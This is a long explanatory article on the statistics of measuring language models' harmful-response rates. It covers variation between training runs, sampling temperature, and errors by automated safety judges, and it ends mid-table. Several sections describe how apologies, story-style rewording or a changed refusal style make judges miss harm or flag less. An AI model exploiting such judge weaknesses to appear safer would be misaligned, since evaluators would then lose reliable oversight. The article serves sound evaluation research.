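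These rates are far above the 1–3% that this kind of claim usually concerns, so the 9-point figure does not apply to such claims. A 3% rate cannot fall by 9 points. Researchers can still use the same method at lower rates, repeating the training and comparing the spread between runs with the spread that sampling alone would produce.

Suppose the developer in the running example trains five times and counts 5, 2, 9, 4 and 12 harmful responses out of 400. The run with 12 shows no improvement. The average is 6.4 and the variance is 16.3, compared with a binomial variance of 6.3. Sampling alone would make the ratio of these variances this large about 3.5% of the time. The excess suggests that training runs differ with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. For a conclusion about the training method drawn from one run, combining this variation with the paired standard error of 0.83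 points gives a standard error of about 1.15 points. The announced drop of 1.75 points is then 1.5 standard errors instead of 2.1.

Sometimes a comparison is too small to separate the effects of training from those of sampling. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two training runs with identical settings, each tested on ten prompts at a temperature of 0.7. After a simulated attack, one model refused 20% of the requests and the other 40%, a difference of two responses. Either training or sampling could have caused that difference.

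### Training on nothing new

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning itself changes the harmful-response rate, apart from the content of the data. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers, again with five seeds. The rate stayed much lower than after training on the human-written answers. So most of the damage came from new content or a new format, and little came from LoRA or reduced numerical precision.

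A model can become safer after fine-tuning even when the training includes no safety data. After one epoch on its own answers to the Dolly questions, the model was safer than the baseline, though it ended slightly less safe after more training. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also became safer after fine-tuning on the ordinary versions of Dolly and Alpaca, which Fraser and colleagues attribute to safeguards that OpenAI seems to apply during fine-tuning or afterward. As in the SaLoRA example, showing how much safety examples contributed to a reported drop requires a comparison with the same training without them, ideally with several seeds.

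### How often a single prompt changes its verdict

An overall rate can stay steady while many individual verdicts change. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model responded to every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for 70,080 responses in all. The seeds controlled only the sampling of responses, and the models' weights never changed. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

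Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 responses, with an average of 24.9%. With only two labels, the average fell to 17.8% if partial answers counted as compliance and 11.4% if they counted as refusals. Even at a fixed temperature, the label changed for 4.9–12.0% of prompts at a temperature of zero and 12.6–23.6% at a temperature of one. Some of these changes came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical text.

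These percentages do not measure how far the overall rate would move in a retest, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. They also depend on the number of responses per prompt and the mix of prompts. A prompt that draws a harmful response 2% of the time has a 33% chance of producing both harmful and harmless responses in 20 tries. For the Llama model, 89% of copyright requests had fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did.

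Larsen also calculated how often the label from a few responses matches the majority label from all 20. For Llama, the label from one response matched for 92.5% of prompts and the label from three matched for 95.1%, and Larsen recommends using at least three. More responses help, but when harm is rare, their labels should be averaged, because a majority vote can understate the rate. If a model responds harmfully to every prompt 10% of the time, its harmful-response rate is 10%, but a majority vote would give 2.8% with three responses and almost exactly zero with 20.

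### What a temperature of zero hides

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, so many developers do it. Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. In the simplest case, a one-word response, the model always gives whichever answer has a probability above 50%, which rounds each prompt's probability of harm to 0 or 1.

In Miller's example, the prompts' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of one, the variance between prompts is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At a temperature of zero, the variance within prompts disappears, but the variance between them rises to 1/4. The total is the same, and the developer can no longer reduce any of it by sampling more responses per prompt. Wang observed a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise (between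 prompts) dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise (within prompts) at 0.8, but the total was similar.

Rounding can also bias the rate. In another of Miller's examples, it turns an average of 2/3 into 3/4. For a mostly safe model, rounding often lowers the rate instead, because a prompt that draws a harmful response 10% of the time counts as harmless. Rounding also distorts comparisons before and after fine-tuning. If training lowers a prompt's probability of harm from 40% to 2%, the result at temperature zero stays harmless, but a drop from 51% to 49% changes it from harmful to harmless.

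The responses that Angell and colleagues sampled show that testing at a temperature of zero can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Besides the Llama model described earlier, three other models responded harmfully to only 0.3–1.6% of requests at a temperature of zero, but to 18–64% at least once in 10,000 tries at a temperature of one. One of them, a Qwen model, tied with Llama at 1.6% at a temperature of zero, but at a temperature of one it reached 64% and Llama reached 74%.

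Even at temperature zero, responses are not always repeatable. Larsen got identical text from all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most such variation to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches whose size varies with load, and the batch size can change the order of addition. If two candidates for the next word are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the response follows from that word.

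Testing at temperature zero makes sense if users will get the model at zero. Otherwise it is better to test at the temperature they will get and average several responses per prompt.

### A claim about a model or about a method

How many training runs a developer needs depends on the claim. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between a model as an *artifact* and the *procedure* that produced it. "This released model gives fewer harmful responses than its predecessor" is a claim about two artifacts. Users will get exactly those weights, so it doesn't matter what another seed would have produced, and one training run is enough. The uncertainty comes from the prompts, the responses and the judge. "Our training method reduces harmful responses" is a claim about a procedure, and a single run provides only one sample of that procedure's results, however many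 prompts the developer uses.

Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT, an older language model, with different seeds to study training procedures. Their *Multi-Bootstrap* randomly resamples both training runs and test items with replacement, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times to produce an interval. This avoids treating five runs on 400 prompts as 2,000 independent results. A developer can use it to compare several fine-tuned models with one fixed baseline. To claim that the fine-tuning method also works on other baselines, the developer should fine-tune several baseline models and compare each with its own starting point.

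Repeating only the fine-tuning can miss a lot of variation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained 75 small models, using 25 datasets with three runs each. They gave every model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the final models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. Comparing two datasets using one model from each ranked them in the opposite order from their six-model averages 23.4% of the time. The models' rates of failing to refuse were high, and some of the variation would cancel in a before-and-after comparison.

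In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) surveyed the model cards (the descriptions published with models) of 300 fine-tuned language models and found that only three reported more than one run. They also show why an average over runs isn't enough. One of their recipes for training a hallucination detector usually scored about 0.97, but about one run in five fell below the required level, and some scored close to random guessing. The average fell between the two groups, at a score that almost no run had.

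Developers who plan to reuse a training method therefore learn more from the result of each run than from the average. Five runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, by the same formula as for a test with no harmful responses. Lowering that limit below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. Few developers can afford 59 runs of a large model, but even three to five would show whether the run in the announcement was typical.

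## Can errors by the automated judge create or hide a drop?

The calculations so far assume that the judge labels every response correctly. In the running example, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses would flag about eight out of 400 even if the model never responded harmfully, which is more than the five flagged for the fine-tuned model. Two models that never respond harmfully could fairly easily produce the counts in the example, because this judge would flag 12 or more of 400 harmless responses about 11% of the time, and five or fewer about 19% of the time.

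### From the true rate to the observed rate

Flagged responses include the harmful ones that the judge catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. So

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and fine-tuning halves the true rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. The observed rate falls from 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.88% to 0.005 × 0.90 + 0.995 × 0.02 = 2.44%, a relative drop of only 15%. About 69% of the flags are false before fine-tuning and 82% after it, because harmless responses are so much more common than harmful ones.

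Subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed drop = true drop × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The factor here is 0.88, so the absolute drop shrinks only from 0.50 to 0.44 percentage points. The relative drop shrinks far more because false flags inflate the baseline rate it is divided by. Missed harm alone would not change the relative drop. If the judge missed 10% of harmful responses but never flagged a harmless one, both measured rates would shrink by a tenth and the relative drop would still be 50%.

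False flags also add noise. With separate prompt sets and the power formula used earlier, detecting a fall in the share of responses flagged from 2.88% to 2.44% takes about 21,000 prompts per model. With a perfect judge, detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 per model.

A specificity of 98% is realistic. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), compared its judge with human labels on 400 responses. The judge flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. Half the responses in the sample were flagged. If flags were less common in the full test, unweighted figures overstate the false flags and understate the missed harm. Some judges flag far more harmless responses. The combination of judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flagged 37.9% of safe responses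 and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. It had the best balance of errors among the candidates, and its developers had tuned it to miss as little harm as possible.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | True fall from 3% to 1% appears as | True fall from 1% to 0.5% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 3.00% to 1.00% (−67%) | 1.00% to 0.50% (−50%) |
| Misses some harm | 90% | 100% | 2.70% to 0.90% (−67%) | 0.90% to 0.45% (−50%) |
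| Example above | 90% | 98% | 4.64% to 2.88% (−38%) | 2.88% to 2.44% (−15%) |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 76.4% | 97.7% | 4.52% to 3.04% (−33%) | 3.04% to 2.67% (−12%) |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | 83.6% | 62.1% | 39.3% to 38.4% (−2%) | 38.4% to 38.1% (−1%) |

### Correcting for the errors

Solving the first formula for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for screening tests:

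true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the observed rate of 2.88%, the formula gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.01, the true rate of 1%. With a sensitivity of 0.90, it gives the following results for the running example:

| Assumed specificity | Baseline model | Fine-tuned model | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.33% | 1.39% | 1.94 points | 58% |
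| 99.5% | 2.79% | 0.84% | 1.96 points | 70% |
| 99% | 2.25% | 0.28% | 1.97 points | 88% |
| 98% | 1.14% | −0.85% | 1.99 points | impossible |

The judge's specificity has little effect on the absolute drop, as long as it is the same for both models. But the relative drop is so sensitive to specificity that a developer who knows it only to within a percentage point can't reliably report a relative drop.

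Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the estimator often produces negative estimates, and that it treats the test's accuracy as known when researchers have only estimated it. An example from Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, shows how much uncertainty about the test's accuracy can matter. In a health study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance came from uncertainty in the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people in a separate validation study.

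Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in a confidence interval for language-model judges. A developer first has people label a calibration set of responses, m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless, and measures the judge's errors on it. If r is the observed rate on n test prompts and p the corrected rate, the variance of p is approximately

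[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + p² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)².

The first term comes from the test prompts, the second from estimating the specificity and the third from estimating the sensitivity. The interval is roughly p ± 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Before calculating the interval, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect label to each calibration group and adjust the test counts similarly, which improves the interval for small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

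When harm is rare, p² is tiny and the specificity term dominates. To know a specificity of 98% to within half a point, with 95% confidence, a developer needs

m₀ = 0.98 × 0.02 × (1.96 / 0.005)² ≈ 3,000

labelled harmless responses. Half a point is also the size of the fall from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose the developer labels 3,000 harmless and 65 harmful responses and runs the judge on 4,670 test prompts. The 95% interval around a true rate of 1% is then about ±0.8 points. If people had instead labelled 3,065 randomly chosen test responses directly, the interval would have been about ±0.35 points.

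Lee and colleagues show that, with unlimited test prompts and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 98%, using human labels to calibrate the judge gives a more precise estimate than using them to measure harm directly only if the true rate is between about 2.2% and 97.8%. With the example's 90% sensitivity, the lower threshold rises to about 2.9%. Many of the rates that developers now report are below these thresholds, so human labels are better used to measure harm directly. But this comparison applies to estimating a single rate. In the absolute drop between two models, uncertainty about the judge's specificity cancels out if the judge makes the same errors on both.

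A developer who only wants to show that the true rate is below some limit can convert the limit to an observed rate instead of converting the result to a true rate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. For the example judge, a true rate below 1% corresponds to an observed rate below 2.88%. The test should allow for uncertainty in the converted limit.

When a judge flags nothing, correcting for the cases it misses does little, because the estimator has no positive rate to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines a judge of customer-service conversations that caught only about a fifth of defect patterns, reports one set where the judge flagged no defects. The rule of three from the discussion of clean results therefore needs adjusting. If the judge catches a share s of harmful responses, the upper limit on the harmful-response rate after no flags on n prompts is about 3/(s × n).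 For 400 prompts and a sensitivity of 0.2, that is 3.75% instead of 0.75%. The developer can learn s only from human labels.

### Rewording the judge prompt

A judge's error rates also depend on its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label every response with each of 12 judge prompts. The prompts shared one definition of harm but differed in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim or an overall assessment, and in whether they gave the judge the persona of a safety expert. Each of these four combinations came in three wordings.

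DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 points. Rewording alone, within one of the four combinations, moved it by up to 20.1 points. Most of the instability came from copyright requests, where people could reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase is harmful. Their rate swung by 39.6 points. Since a quarter of the requests concern copyright, this alone can move an overall rate by almost 10 points, compared with a swing of about 12 points in the six models' average. No other category swung by more than 5.4 points, so a test set without copyright requests would probably be much more stable.

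Swings were smaller for models with low rates, but still large compared with the drops developers report. GPT-4.1 ranged from 3.2% to 5.2%, and MiniMax M2 from 0% to 4.2%. Someone who tested MiniMax M2 with one wording before fine-tuning and another afterwards could report that harmful responses had disappeared even if the model had not changed. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording was most accurate.

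A before-and-after comparison should use the same judge prompt for both models, because part of the judge's error then cancels. Across the 12 judge prompts, the rates for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied by 18.6 and 17.1 points, but the difference between them varied by only 9 points. The choice of prompt still changed which model had the higher rate, with GLM-5 7.2 points above Sonnet under one prompt and 1.8 points below it under another.

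The order of the models was more consistent across judge prompts when their rates differed widely. With every prompt, DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it, although DeepSeek's lead over GPT-4.1 ranged from 10 to 32 points. The stability of MiniMax's position is doubtful, even though Zhang describes both extremes as stable. When Zhang resampled the requests, the order of MiniMax and GPT-4.1 differed between at least two judge prompts in 51.5% of the resamples.

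### Errors that differ between the two models

The judge's errors cancel out of the absolute drop only if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models' responses. Suppose the true rate stays at 1%, but the judge's specificity is 98% for the baseline model and 99% for the fine-tuned one, perhaps because the fine-tuned model words its refusals differently. The observed rate then falls by 34%, from 2.88% to 1.89%. Judge errors can also hide a real improvement. If the true rate halves from 1% to 0.5% while specificity slips from 98% to 97.5%, the observed rate rises slightly, from 2.88% to 2.94%.

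Edwards and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the errors separately in each group unless there is good reason to think they are equal. But when the judge's specificity is near 98% on both models, measuring the difference to within half a percentage point takes about 6,000 labelled harmless responses from each model.

The largest comparison of judges suggests that it is not safe to assume equal errors. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran ten kinds of attack on 25 models and had two widely used judges, HarmBench's classifier (based on Llama 2) and StrongREJECT's (based on Gemma), label all 5,269,564 responses. StrongREJECT's judge reported lower attack success rates, as its stricter definition would predict, but the gap varied by up to 25% between attacks and 24% between models. This variation matters because a constant gap would have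 done little harm to comparisons. The gap varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model, which is close to what a developer faces when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

Beyer and colleagues could not say which judge was wrong because they had no human labels. They did have human labels for a smaller case, a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. According to the automated judge, o1 failed on about 12.5% of requests and Claude on 21.1% (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers put the rates at 8% and 10% (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had overstated Claude's failure rate by 11 percentage points and o1's by only 4.5, which accounted for most of the apparent gap.

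A single judge can also exaggerate the effect of a change to one model. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a safety prompt that told four medical assistants to check whether they had enough evidence before answering. The study involved no fine-tuning, but it compared 1,200 pairs of responses from before and after the change. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the share of overconfident answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. The drop was about half as large, 13.1 points, when Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the same responses.

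In a physician review of 72 responses, GPT-5.4-nano had a specificity of only 0.55, meaning it wrongly flagged 45% of the safe answers. At that rate, it could not have flagged as few as 24.7% of the responses to the safety prompt. The reviewed sample may have been unusually hard to judge, because Afrasyab had selected it to contain more unsafe answers. If it was not, GPT-5.4-nano must have made fewer false flags with the safety prompt than without it, which would account for part of the 24.7-point drop. The prompt helped according to both judges, and other experiments in the study support this, so the main doubt is how much it helped.

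### What a flag is worth

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels to check how often an automated judge is correct when it flags a response as harmful. Its team attacked four open models with 100 HarmBench requests, then had people label a large sample of the responses that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged.

The abstract gives 6,642 labels and the introduction 6,442. The first number is right, because the team labelled 2,370 responses itself and hired people to label another 4,272. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages must be swapped, which means people agreed with only about 22% of the flags. The paper says that each successive level of harm from 1 to 5 had fewer responses, so levels 3 to 5, which count as harmful, could not have held 78% of them.

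That 22% is the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, for this mixture of models and attacks. Precision depends on how common harm is and how many attempts the attack makes. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless response. If its errors are independent, a judge with 98% specificity has an 18% chance of flagging at least one of ten harmless responses. With 10,000 harmless responses, the chance is 63% even at 99.99% specificity. The finding that some models respond harmfully to most requests at least once in 10,000 attempts is therefore reliable only if the judge is exceptionally accurate.

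The title refers to a second result, that four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of which were harmful. Their average accuracy is 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. This low accuracy shows that a second judge is little help in sorting the first one's true flags from its false ones. It doesn't show that safety judges are usually no better than chance, because one judge had already flagged every response in the sample as harmful, rightly or wrongly. The sample therefore left out all the plain refusals that judges easily pass. If StrongREJECT's judge flags 3% of responses in an ordinary test, another judge could guess at random on those and still label the other 97% correctly.

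Since nobody labelled the unflagged responses, *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't estimate how much harm the judge missed. The full relationship is

true rate = observed rate × precision / sensitivity.

The paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by precision alone. This removes false flags but leaves the rate too low whenever the judge also misses harmful responses.

### Panels of judges

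A common response to unreliable judges is to take a majority vote of several, which works well if their errors are independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built ten judges from five open models with two judge prompts each, and had them choose the better of two responses. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. By the same formula as for families of similar prompts, the ten judges provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. On a dataset of safety comparisons, they were equivalent to 2.9 independent judges.

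Stronger judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. On general comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. On the safety comparisons, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, below their individual average of 71%. Adding weaker open models provided more independent information and raised the majority vote's accuracy to 71%.

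Other studies of panels had similar results, though none of them used rare harmful responses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and the best single judge matched or outperformed it. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes by the Qwen3 judges had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

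Panels can also make a weak result look significant if each vote is counted as a separate observation, so that ten judges labeling 100 pairs of responses produce 1,000 observations. When Hossain and colleagues counted votes this way in repeated samples of 100 pairs, the difference in up to 28% of the samples was significant only because of the extra votes. A developer with a panel should combine its votes into one label per response before running any significance test.

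When harm is rare, a panel of judges may be more useful with a stricter rule than a majority vote. Suppose two judges each have a specificity of 98% and a response counts as harmful only if both flag it. If their errors were independent, the share of harmless responses flagged would fall from 2% to 0.04%. With error correlations of 0.21 and 0.56, like those above, it would fall to about 0.45% and 1.1%. These reductions are much smaller but still worthwhile, since false flags distort a low rate the most. The stricter rule would also miss some additional harmful responses, and the judges' error correlations on harmless responses might differ from those on pairs.

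### Reading the responses

Agreement between judges, or between a judge and a person, is a poor measure of accuracy when nearly all the labels are the same. If 1% of responses are harmful, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human reviewer 99% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when judges assessed translations of the same advice. One judge's safety labels matched 98.7% of the time across six languages, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, with the number of human labels used to estimate each.

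Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense. This can reveal a judge that fails completely. But if the true rate of harmful responses is 1%, a random sample of 100 contains only about one, which is too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity well. The same sample can estimate a specificity near 98% only to within about 2.7 percentage points.

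The temptation is to read only the flagged responses, because there are so few of them. In the running example there are 17, and reading them would show which flags are false. But the 388 unflagged responses from the baseline model and the 395 from the fine-tuned one could still contain missed harm. If the judge misses more harm in the fine-tuned model's responses, the rate will appear to fall however carefully someone checks the flags. A random sample of the unflagged responses is needed as well, and the two parts then combine:

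harmful responses ≈ flagged × precision + unflagged × share of the unflagged sample that is harmful.

Even a fairly large sample can leave a lot of uncertainty about how many harmful responses the judge missed. If the developer reads 100 of the baseline model's 388 unflagged responses and finds no harm, the other 288 could still include as many as nine harmful ones by the usual 5% standard, nearly as many as the 12 responses the judge flagged.

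Afrasyab's study looked for missed harm in another way. Physicians labeled 72 responses, which Afrasyab chose without looking at any judge's labels, favoring questions with missing information and prompts that pushed the model to commit to an answer. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six responses that most of the physicians called unsafe, but with so few cases, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 61% to 100%. Afrasyab also discarded one physician's labels for another set of responses. That physician had called 87.8% of them unsafe, after calling only 5.8% unsafe in an earlier set, and had given nearly identical explanations for most of them. Human labels therefore need checking too, ideally by having two people label the same responses without knowing which model wrote them.

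With 400 prompts, the simplest solution is for one person to read all 800 responses in the running example, which would take about 13 hours at a minute each. This avoids the correction formula, and at rates this low it uses the reviewer's time better than calibrating a judge.

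## Is the model safer, or does it only refuse differently?

Judge errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison only if the judge makes them equally often on both models' responses, a condition related to measurement invariance in psychometrics. Fine-tuning can easily violate this condition because a model learns the tone, length and caveats of its target responses along with their content. A model trained on bare refusals refuses in a sentence, while one trained on explanatory refusals may restate the request, describe the danger and suggest an alternative. If the judge tends to rate responses as harmful when they contain certain words, or as safe when they contain an apology, its error rate can change even though the model gives harmful help as often as before.

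Some developers change the style on purpose. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for making refusals more constructive, describes growing research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Training for an unrelated task can change the style even more. In the datasets that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, target responses averaged 676 tokens (words or parts of words) for Alpaca and exactly one token for a set of multiple-choice science questions.

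### A third fewer flags for the same harm

In the earlier example of unequal errors, the observed rate fell by 34%, from 2.88% to 1.89%, because the judge's specificity rose from 98% to 99% while the true rate stayed at 1%. With 10,000 prompts per model and a sensitivity of 0.90, the judge correctly flags 90 of each model's 100 harmful responses. It also wrongly flags 198 of the baseline model's 9,900 harmless responses but only 99 of the fine-tuned model's, perhaps because the fine-tuned model no longer repeats the details of a request while refusing it. The total number of flags falls from 288 to 189 entirely because there are 99 fewer false positives.

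Significance tests can't detect this problem. The drop is about 4.6 standard errors with separate prompts for each model, and adding prompts would only make the drop look more convincing.

When harm is rare, the observed rate depends much less on the judge's sensitivity than on its specificity. If specificity stays at 98% and sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.66, the observed rate falls only from 2.88% to 2.64%. Changing specificity by one percentage point changes this rate about four times as much as that 24-point drop in sensitivity. If the judge made no false positives, though, the same drop would cut the observed rate by 27%.

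Correcting for the judge's errors can make the estimate worse if the developer measures those errors only on the baseline model. Applying the baseline's specificity of 98% to the fine-tuned model's observed harmful rate of 1.89% gives a corrected rate of −0.1%, as if training had removed all harm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction magnifies any difference in the judge's errors between the two models, and magnifies it more as the judge gets worse. On a set of biology questions, one such correction gave a high-confidence but wrong result for which model was more accurate. Those questions had known answers and did not test safety, but the same algebra applies to safety tests.

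### How much style moves a judge

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges which of two responses was safer, with a tie as an option. In one test, the second response was a copy of the first with an apology for being unable to respond added at the start. Any harmful content remained in the copy, so the right answer was always a tie. One judge's net preference for the apologetic copy reached 98%, where 100% would mean choosing it every time. Eight others had a net preference for it of at least 39%, one had almost no preference, and one preferred the original.

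This result comes from choosing the safer of two answers, whereas a harmful-response rate comes from labelling answers one at a time. A judge comparing near-identical texts can tell them apart by little except the apology. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant instead paired answers from two different models and added the apology to one answer in each pair, the models' win rates shifted by at most 15 points. Rewording responses to make them longer shifted win rates by less than 2.5 points. Using a panel of three judges with opposing biases reduced the effect of apologies but did not eliminate it.

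The judges in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones seem less susceptible to bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured susceptibility to 12 biases and found an average of 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Susceptibility to length bias alone was 66.0%, 22.5% and 11.2%, respectively. Even the lowest of these rates would matter in a comparison that depends on one or two percentage points.

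Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, studied a case closer to measuring a harmful-response rate, because their judges labelled single responses. They had a language model rewrite each of 50 harmful and 50 harmless human-labelled responses as a bullet list, a news report and a story. New human labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had left the harm unchanged. Bullet points made little difference to the four judges. The story style raised the share of harmful responses missed from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard.

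The rate of false flags also changed, and false flags matter more when harmful responses are rare. With the story style, HarmBench's classifier flagged 14% of harmless responses instead of 22%, while Llama Guard flagged 18% instead of 12%. For a model with a true harm rate of 1%, these error rates would lower the harm rate measured by HarmBench's classifier by 36% and raise the one measured by Llama Guard by 46%. But the changes in false-flag rates come from only four harmless responses for HarmBench's classifier and three for Llama Guard, so their exact sizes mean little. The false-flag rates are also far higher than in an ordinary test with many plain refusals.

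Changing the system prompt can make a model look safer to an automated judge even when it complies with no fewer harmful requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, tested the same Llama 2 weights with and without the original system prompt on 200 unsafe prompts and labelled every response by hand. They found no full compliance in either condition. GPT-4, labelling the same responses, counted full compliance in 15% of cases with the system prompt and 27% without it, so the 12-point difference came entirely from the judge.

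Good overall accuracy does not rule out a judge that makes more errors in one condition than in another. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, checked an automated judge of made-up factual claims under six prompt conditions. The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.916 out of 1, yet it wrongly flagged 2.6% of acceptable responses in one condition and 33.3% in another. These rates rest on only 38 and 21 acceptable responses, and the differences in false-flag rates across the six conditions were not statistically significant. More convincing evidence comes from 300 matched cases, where an apparent difference of 9.3 points between two conditions shrank to 2.3 when a second language model supplied the labels. Crayton had no human labels, so the second model's labels could also be wrong.

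*A Coin Flip for Safety* includes human labels. By those labels, HarmBench's classifier was right about 45% of the time on a Llama model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time on a Gemma model's. Another judge had already flagged all of these responses, so only the difference between the two models is informative here.

### When the model stops making sense

Fine-tuning can change a model's style so much that its responses no longer answer the prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets: Alpaca, GSM8k (school mathematics), Science10k (science questions with reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science) and BoolQ (true-or-false reading questions). For each model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings and saved the model after each of five epochs. They tested safety with 1,840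 prompts from four benchmarks and compared Llama Guard's harm labels with the SORRY-Bench judge's compliance labels.

Models trained on ARC or BoolQ often answered safety prompts in the format of their training data. When asked for help destroying the evidence of a murder, one model replied only "FALSE", which Llama Guard labelled unsafe. Most responses from a Qwen 4B model trained on ARC were single characters, and Llama Guard labelled many of those unsafe too. Across versions of that model, harm rates rose with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model and is therefore a rough sign of incoherence. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard had misclassified a lack of capability as a lack of safety.

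This matters for methods that are claimed to preserve safety. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced SafeLoRA, which projects LoRA's changes onto a "safety" direction. They reported that a model stayed about as safe as the original even after training on purely malicious data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate plain LoRA model with two SafeLoRA models, the one with the highest accuracy and the one with the lowest harm rate.

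| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
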